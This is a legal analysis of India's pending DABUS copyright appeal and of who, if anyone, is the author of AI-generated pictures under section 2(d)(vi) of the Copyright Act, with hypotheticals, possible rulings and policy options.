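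A Canadian ruling on that argument could be more useful to Kaurav than another American one, because Naolekar borrowed the Supreme Court of Canada's test of skill and judgment in *Modak*. That test excludes a purely mechanical exercise. If a Canadian judge decides whether choosing a photograph, a style and a number meets it, Indian lawyers will have an answer under nearly the same standard. The ruling would not help them with section 2(d)(vi), which has no Canadian counterpart.

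In the United States, Sahni again named himself and RAGHAV as authors. The US Copyright Office's Review Board issued its final refusal in December 2023. It found that the app, not Sahni, had determined how to combine the photograph with the style, and that his contribution could not be separated from the final picture. He sued in California on 8 May 2026, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026). The case is called *Suryast U.S. Enterprises, LLC v. Perlmutter*, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). There seems to have been no ruling yet.

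Sahni now argues in California that he authored "Suryast" by using his photograph to prompt the software. In Delhi, he argues on Thaler's behalf that Thaler's software is the author. The facts differ enough for him to argue both, since Thaler says he gave no prompt, and Sahni's own case does not bind Thaler. But most users of AI tools would want an Indian court to accept the argument he makes in California.

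### A book from a brief goal

Imran is an editor at a children's publisher in Chennai. He tells the company's AI agent to make a 32-page picture book about the monsoon for six-year-olds. The agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, writes the story, prompts an image generator for each page, discards the pictures that don't match, and lays out the book. Imran reads it once and sends it to the printer.

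He started the process and asked for this book. But each picture is a separate artistic work, and he did not specifically ask for the frog on page 17. If paragraph 98 requires a connection with each picture, his connection is weak. The more natural answer is that his request for a picture book included its pictures.

The case is harder if Imran asks for five hundred picture books on whatever subjects the agent predicts will sell, because nothing he does then concerns any one book. He clearly started the process that produced all five hundred, so paragraph 108 would make him the author. Paragraph 98 might not, because he looks much like the developer it excludes.

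Using an agent also removes one of Pandit's reasons for discounting autonomy. At paragraph 112 he relied on the fact that DABUS did not "independently supply the inputs used for the particular work". Imran's agent did supply them, because it wrote the prompts for the pictures. The agent is still not an author because, like DABUS, it is not a "person". But its role weakens the connection between the pictures and the only human who could be their author, and Pandit's test provides no way to tell when that connection is too weak.

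The publisher would like to be the author itself, but the missing copyright term and the two Delhi judgments about companies make that risky. Naming Imran as the author would be safer, and the publisher would ordinarily own the copyright in an employee's work anyway.

The American result would be very different. According to The Fashion Law, Kristina Kashtanova obtained copyright in the text and arrangement of a graphic novel, "Zarya of the Dawn", but not in the images she made with Midjourney. Elisa Shupe's lawyers said she had adjusted almost every line of the novel she wrote with ChatGPT, but her registration covers only how she selected and arranged the text. Imran selected and arranged nothing, so he would probably have no American copyright. On the initiation reading, Indian copyright in the same book would last until sixty years after his death.

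### The developer's claim

The company that makes an image generator could quote Pandit to claim its users' pictures. He says at paragraph 111 that an autonomous system keeps operating within the "architecture, objectives, parameters, training methodology and operational rules" that its designer set. That description fits the developer of a commercial tool at least as well as it fits Thaler. Many developers also have their software rewrite a user's prompt before the image model receives it.

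Most claims of this kind fail under paragraph 98. Leela's developer designed a system that can draw nearly anything, but did nothing to bring about her picture of a tiger drinking tea. The developer's rewriting software may have added some detail to her sentence, but it does this automatically for every user. Pandit was right to include the limit, because without it a few companies could claim a large share of the pictures that people in India now make. Holland & Knight raised a similar worry about American law, asking whether companies that develop generative models might come to dominate if developing a model could make them authors.

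The test is harder to apply to a narrower tool. Suppose a greeting-card company hires artists to draw forty animals and a set of backgrounds, and sells an app that combines them. A customer presses "birthday" and gets a card with an elephant on it. He started the process, but everything a viewer would notice came from the company. An Indian court that adopted the control reading could follow *Nova*, where the programmer, not the player, was the author of the game's frames. A court that adopted the initiation reading would have to treat the customer as the card's author, though the company would still hold copyright in the drawings.

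Contracts usually prevent these disputes, because many developers' terms give the user whatever rights the developer has in the output. But a company can transfer only what it owns, and its terms cannot determine who the statutory author is. If Leela sued a rival café for copying her tiger, the rival could argue that nobody has copyright in it, and her agreement with the developer would not defeat that argument.

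### How much should a user have to do?

The best argument for a low threshold is the text of section 2(d)(vi), which refers to causing a work, not to controlling it. A strict control test would leave the clause with little effect. A low threshold is also easy to apply, because the Office can usually find out who gave the instruction, but it cannot reconstruct how much one prompt contributed to a particular detail of the work.

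It also gives people less reason to hide their use of AI. Neither Kashtanova nor Allen told the American Office about Midjourney when they applied. The Office noticed because her book had attracted media attention and his picture had won a prize. Thousands of less famous applicants could stay silent with little risk, so a high threshold would mostly penalise those who were honest. The problem would be worse in India, which does not require disclosure.

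One argument for a high threshold is the volume of work that users could otherwise own. Under a low threshold, Leela could generate a thousand pictures in an afternoon and own the copyright in each until sixty years after her death. Someone who independently produced a similar tiger would not infringe, because infringement requires copying, but they might have to prove in court that they had not copied hers. It is also unclear why the law should grant such a long monopoly to encourage someone to type a sentence. Thaler's warning about diluting authorship is also a reason not to protect users too easily.

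A high threshold does not necessarily exclude people who use AI seriously. The U.S. Copyright Office said in January 2026 that it had registered thousands of works created with AI, up from the hundreds it had reported a year earlier. The registrations covered only what people had contributed themselves.

Most of the concern about volume belongs under section 13 rather than section 2(d)(vi). A court could accept that Leela caused her picture to be created and still ask whether it shows any of her skill or judgment. That would keep section 2(d)(vi) simple, and courts could exclude the trivial cases under *Modak*. Allen would probably pass that test if he produced his prompts, and Sahni could point to his photograph. Leela and Imran would probably fail. Courts could also protect borderline pictures only against close copying, much as Shupe's registration probably does not stop somebody from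 rearranging her text.

Kaurav could not adopt that approach without reopening the finding in Thaler's favour, because Pandit's order does not identify any choice by Thaler that a viewer could see in the picture. If the railway tracks and the stone archway came from one of his photographs, Thaler could pass in the same way as Sahni. If they did not, a user who typed a careful paragraph into a commercial tool would have a better claim to originality than Thaler does.

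## What can the High Court order, and what would each ruling change?

Kaurav can dismiss the appeal, allow it or send the case back to the Registrar, and he need not adopt Pandit's reasons. The reasons will matter more than the result to everyone except Thaler, because a dismissal could mean either that a person is the author of an AI-generated picture or that nobody is and anyone may copy it.

### The appeal and the judge's powers

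Thaler's right of appeal comes from section 72 of the Act. The current text, in Intellectual Property India's *Chapter XIV*, gives anyone "aggrieved by any final decision or order" of the Registrar three months to appeal to the High Court, not counting time spent waiting for a certified copy. Kaurav issued notice four days before the three months ran out, so Thaler seems to have met the deadline.

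Until April 2021 such an appeal went to an Appellate Board, and section 72 provided no appeal from the Board's decision. Now a single judge hears the case, and the loser has three months to appeal to a Bench of the same court, usually made up of two judges. After that, either side could ask the Supreme Court for special leave to appeal, which the Supreme Court may refuse. Kaurav may also refer the case to a Bench at any stage. That would make sense if he wanted to settle whether a company can be an author, because Endlaw made his rulings as a judge of equal rank.

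Section 72 does not limit the appeal to questions of law, so the judge can ordinarily reconsider the facts too. Nearly all the facts come from Thaler's own account, so Kaurav is as well placed as Pandit to decide what follows from them. He has more reason to defer to the Registrar on the remarks column, to the extent that remarks are discretionary.

New evidence is harder to bring in. Under the Delhi High Court's (2022) rules for its intellectual property division, an appeal generally proceeds on the documents the Registrar had. A party who wants to add others must explain their relevance and ask permission, on principles like those for ordinary civil appeals. A court usually admits a new document only if the earlier tribunal wrongly refused it, the party could not have produced it in time with reasonable care, or the court needs it to decide the case. Thaler took the training photographs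 himself and could presumably have given them to Pandit, so he would probably have to persuade Kaurav that the court needs them.

The same rules make the Copyright Office a respondent, and nobody else contested the application. If Kaurav set no other date for the Office's written reply, the default sixty days would end on 25 January 2027, leaving Thaler time to answer before the March hearing.

India has a single Copyright Office, so a Delhi ruling that the Registrar follows would affect applications from across the country. Other High Courts could still disagree with the ruling when deciding infringement suits.

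### What each ruling would change

| Ruling | Thaler | Copyright Office | Businesses using AI output | Human artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed because DABUS is not a legal person | No registration, but he can apply again in his own name | Can refuse any form that names software as author | Still don't know when a user is the author | Little changes |
| Dismissed because Thaler is the author | Can register the picture if he accepts the role | Gets a test for all computer-generated works | Can trace ownership from the person who caused the work | Compete with AI pictures that clients can own exclusively |
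| Sent back to the Registrar | Can correct the form or add evidence | Has to decide the case again | No change yet | No change yet |
| DABUS named as author for attribution only | Gets the entry he asked for | Has to decide when software deserves credit | Find an author in the register who cannot license anything | Can point to a public record that separates some AI pictures from theirs |
| No author, so no copyright | Cannot stop anyone in India copying the picture | Has to ask applicants how they used AI | Cannot stop others copying output that no person shaped | Can offer clients exclusive rights that AI output lacks |

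### Dismissing the appeal

Kaurav could decide the case most briefly by holding that a "person" in section 2(d)(vi) must be able to hold rights. Thaler accepts that DABUS cannot, so his form would then name something that cannot be an author. Kaurav could assume everything else in Thaler's favour. Pandit started with causation, but a judge who wants to decide no more than necessary would probably start with legal personality.

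That judgment would not help people who use commercial AI tools. Goel, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, treat as unsettled whether prompting or operating an AI system makes someone the person who "causes" a work. The judgment would not settle that question. Pandit's finding about Thaler would remain the Registrar's view, which no court has approved.

To dismiss the appeal and also endorse that finding, Kaurav would have to choose between initiation and creative control, and then explain why Thaler's acts were enough for this picture. The finding would be part of the decision if he rejected DABUS because Thaler caused the picture. If he instead rejected DABUS because it is not a person and then added that Thaler is the author, the result would not depend on that addition, and later judges could disregard it.

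Businesses have the most to gain from a clear test. *Invisible Clause* (Goyal, 2026) begins with a start-up's sale, as the buyer's lawyers check employment, consultancy and development agreements. If an AI coding assistant wrote most of the start-up's app, section 2(d)(vi) could apply to the app, because the Act treats computer programs as literary works.

If the engineer who ran the assistant is the author, the start-up ordinarily owns the code as her employer. If the author is a freelance consultant who ran it, the start-up needs a signed assignment. If nobody is the author, there is no copyright in the code to transfer, and the buyer would have to rely on keeping the code secret. The lawyers can find out who ran the tool, but at present they can't find out whether the law treats that person as the author.

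Thaler would gain less than it might seem from a ruling that he is the author. If he is, he already owns the copyright and can sue without registering it. The judgment would confirm his authorship, but his opponents abroad could also cite its finding that he caused DABUS's output.

### Sending the case back

Thaler cannot easily complain that he had no chance to amend, because Pandit offered him one. Pandit explains at paragraph 190 that he rejected the application because naming DABUS was Thaler's "deliberate and continuing case". An appeal court has little reason to let a party undo a choice he made knowingly.

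Pandit left some arguments unanswered, including those about the General Clauses Act and commissioned works, but these are questions of law that Kaurav can answer himself. The missing facts are a better reason for a fresh decision. Pandit never established what Thaler did to start this picture, or how DABUS chose it from the candidates. If Kaurav thinks authorship or originality depends on those facts, he could tell the Registrar to find them.

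If Thaler changes his mind about the form, Kaurav could let him amend the 2022 application or leave him to file a new one. Intepat points out that Pandit kept a remedy open without specifying the procedure. Copyright does not depend on the filing date, so the options differ mainly in how much delay they cause, though delay has been considerable in this case. It would help if Kaurav set a firm deadline, which Gedela did not do.

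### Naming DABUS for attribution only

To give Thaler the entry he wants, Kaurav would have to read "author" to mean DABUS in the register and Thaler almost everywhere else in the Act. Kaurav would also need a legal basis for Thaler's ownership, which Thaler has so far failed to provide.

Other applicants would then ask to name the software they had used. The Office would have to decide whether a spelling checker or a photo filter qualifies, and if not, how autonomous a program must be. Pandit had Thaler's description of DABUS, but a customer of a commercial image generator usually cannot describe how the generator works. Entering Thaler as author with a neutral remark about DABUS would give the public nearly as much information and avoid most of these problems.

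### Holding that nobody is the author

Kaurav could reach this result by deciding that the picture is unoriginal, or that nobody had enough control over it to satisfy section 2(d)(vi). The second ground leaves a gap in the reasoning, because section 13 provides that copyright "shall subsist" in original artistic works and does not expressly require an author for a work first published in India. Kaurav would have to infer that requirement from other provisions, chiefly section 17, which makes the author the first owner of the copyright. The inference is reasonable, since a copyright that nobody owns is of no use to anyone, but he would need to explain it.

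Indian law would then be close to American law. Companies would have to protect AI output through contracts, trade marks and secrecy, and a defendant in a copyright suit would have good reason to ask how the claimant had made the work. Some illustrators would benefit. A snack company that wants to stop rivals using its mascot would have a reason to pay a person to draw it, although a trade mark could provide some of the same protection. But an illustrator who uses AI for her backgrounds would have to show which parts were hers.

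None of these rulings would decide whether developers may train AI systems on her pictures. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) reports that the same court considered that separate question in *ANI v. OpenAI*.

### Should the judge leave it to Parliament?

Hariharan argued that only an amendment to the Act could make autonomous AI systems authors, and Pandit agreed. This is a persuasive objection to Thaler's request. Somebody would have to decide who exercises an AI author's rights, when its copyright ends and who is liable for its infringements. A judge deciding an appeal about a single picture is badly placed to write those rules.

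But it gives Kaurav no reason to avoid deciding who "causes" a computer-generated work. Parliament enacted those words in 1994, and courts routinely interpret statutes. Parliament can amend the Act if it disagrees with his interpretation.

In its 161st report, in 2021, an Indian parliamentary committee recommended "a separate category of rights for AI and AI-related works", as quoted in SpicyIP's *Union Minister of State for Commerce and Industry clarifies Current IPR Regime* (2024). A separate category would not necessarily make software an author, because the new right could belong to whoever ran the system, much as a film's producer holds the rights in a film.

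On 9 February 2024, Som Parkash, a junior commerce minister, answered written questions in the upper house about what the government thought of that recommendation, whether it would amend the Copyright Act for AI-generated content, and what it was doing about writers and artists who objected to their work being used to train AI. He said that the existing law was good enough and that the government planned no amendment. He added that commercial users of generative AI needed permission from copyright owners unless an exception applied.

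Thaler relied on this reply under a doctrine called *contemporanea expositio*, by which courts give weight to how officials have understood a statute. The doctrine is a poor fit because its name means "contemporaneous explanation" and the reply came thirty years later. Pandit read the reply as supporting his own view of section 2(d)(vi), and added that a minister's statement could not alter the Act in any case.

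Another phrase in the press release favours Pandit, though neither his extract nor Thaler's includes it. According to the copy in Tax Management India's *Existing IPR regime well-equipped to protect AI generated works* (2024), intellectual property gives exclusive rights to owners "who are legal persons". But nobody had asked Parkash whether software could be an author, so his answer is weak evidence for either side.

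The ministry's February 2024 reply has also become harder to present as a settled official view of copyright and AI. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* contrasts the ministry's confidence then with a December 2025 finding by one of its own departments that copyright law was insufficient. That finding was about training, so it does not show that officials had changed their minds about authorship.

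### The missing paper on authorship

That department is the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which also oversees the Copyright Office. In April 2025 it set up an eight-member committee on AI and copyright under Himani Pande, a senior DPIIT official. The committee split its work into two papers.

The first, published on 8 December 2025, is about AI training. According to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), it would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not opt out. Developers would pay a new central body royalties linked to their revenue, and owners would have to register their works to receive a share.

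This scheme makes the authorship question more pressing, because a person who owns copyright in the result of a prompt could presumably register it and claim royalties too. Someone could generate a hundred thousand pictures and collect money meant for painters, unless the rules excluded AI output or set very low royalties for it. The committee would have to specify which works count, and it left that to the second paper.

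Pande told reporters that the second paper would cover the "copyrightability of AI generated content, and its authorship", according to Rediff's *AI Copyright*. She expected it in about two months. On 4 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* reported that the committee had not yet prepared the paper, and it does not seem to have appeared since. DPIIT has therefore not proposed who should be the author of AI output.

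An amendment on authorship is probably some way off as well. A news report carried by LexisNexis said the government was likely to amend the Act after the second paper. Bar and Bench's *India's generative AI moment* argues that any legislation on AI and copyright should begin by defining authorship, which DPIIT has left until later. Kaurav may not have a government proposal to consider in March. For now, Pandit's order is the most detailed official Indian statement on the subject.

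### Does AI output need copyright?

Thaler told Pandit that protecting AI-generated works mattered to industry, but Pandit thought it unnecessary to rule on that. Kaurav can probably avoid ruling on it too, unless he finds that the wording of section 2(d)(vi) supports two readings equally well and wants to know which has better consequences.

The usual argument for copyright is that works cost more to make than to copy. Suppose a publisher spends ₹20 lakh (2 million rupees) on a school science course. It spends ₹50,000 on three thousand AI-drawn diagrams and the rest on teachers who check and correct them. If a rival may copy the whole course, the rival can charge little more than the cost of printing. The publisher may then not recover its costs, and may not produce another course.

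Most of that money paid for human work, so ordinary copyright would cover some of it. The teachers' corrections and their selection and arrangement of the diagrams might qualify. But many diagrams will have needed no correction. Checking those took expertise but added nothing to the pictures, and under *Modak* effort alone is not enough for copyright. A rival could therefore copy them individually. This gap is the best reason to protect AI output in its own right.

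The argument is much weaker for Leela's tiger. She needed a picture for her menu and would have made one even if others could copy it. Developers of image generators already earn money from subscriptions, and copyright in their customers' pictures adds little to that. DABUS makes pictures without any incentive, so naming it as author would not lead to more of them.

Protection also has drawbacks. It restricts what other people may copy, and it makes AI pictures a closer substitute for commissioned ones, because the client gets exclusive rights either way. That would hurt illustrators who never use AI, but those who do might gain, since they would have less to prove about their own contribution.

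The British government found little use of section 9(3), which suggests that the incentive is weak. But for most of the time the clause has been in force, computers generated little worth copying. The evidence may be different now that a publisher can generate three thousand diagrams in a morning.

The case for protection is therefore fairly good where people have spent money on choosing and checking the output, and poor where somebody has only typed a sentence. The Act does not let a court give even carefully checked work a short term of protection. Kaurav can find only that a picture has copyright until sixty years after its author's death, or that it has none. Parliament could protect AI output for ten years from the date it was made, prohibit only close copying, and require applicants to disclose their use of AI.
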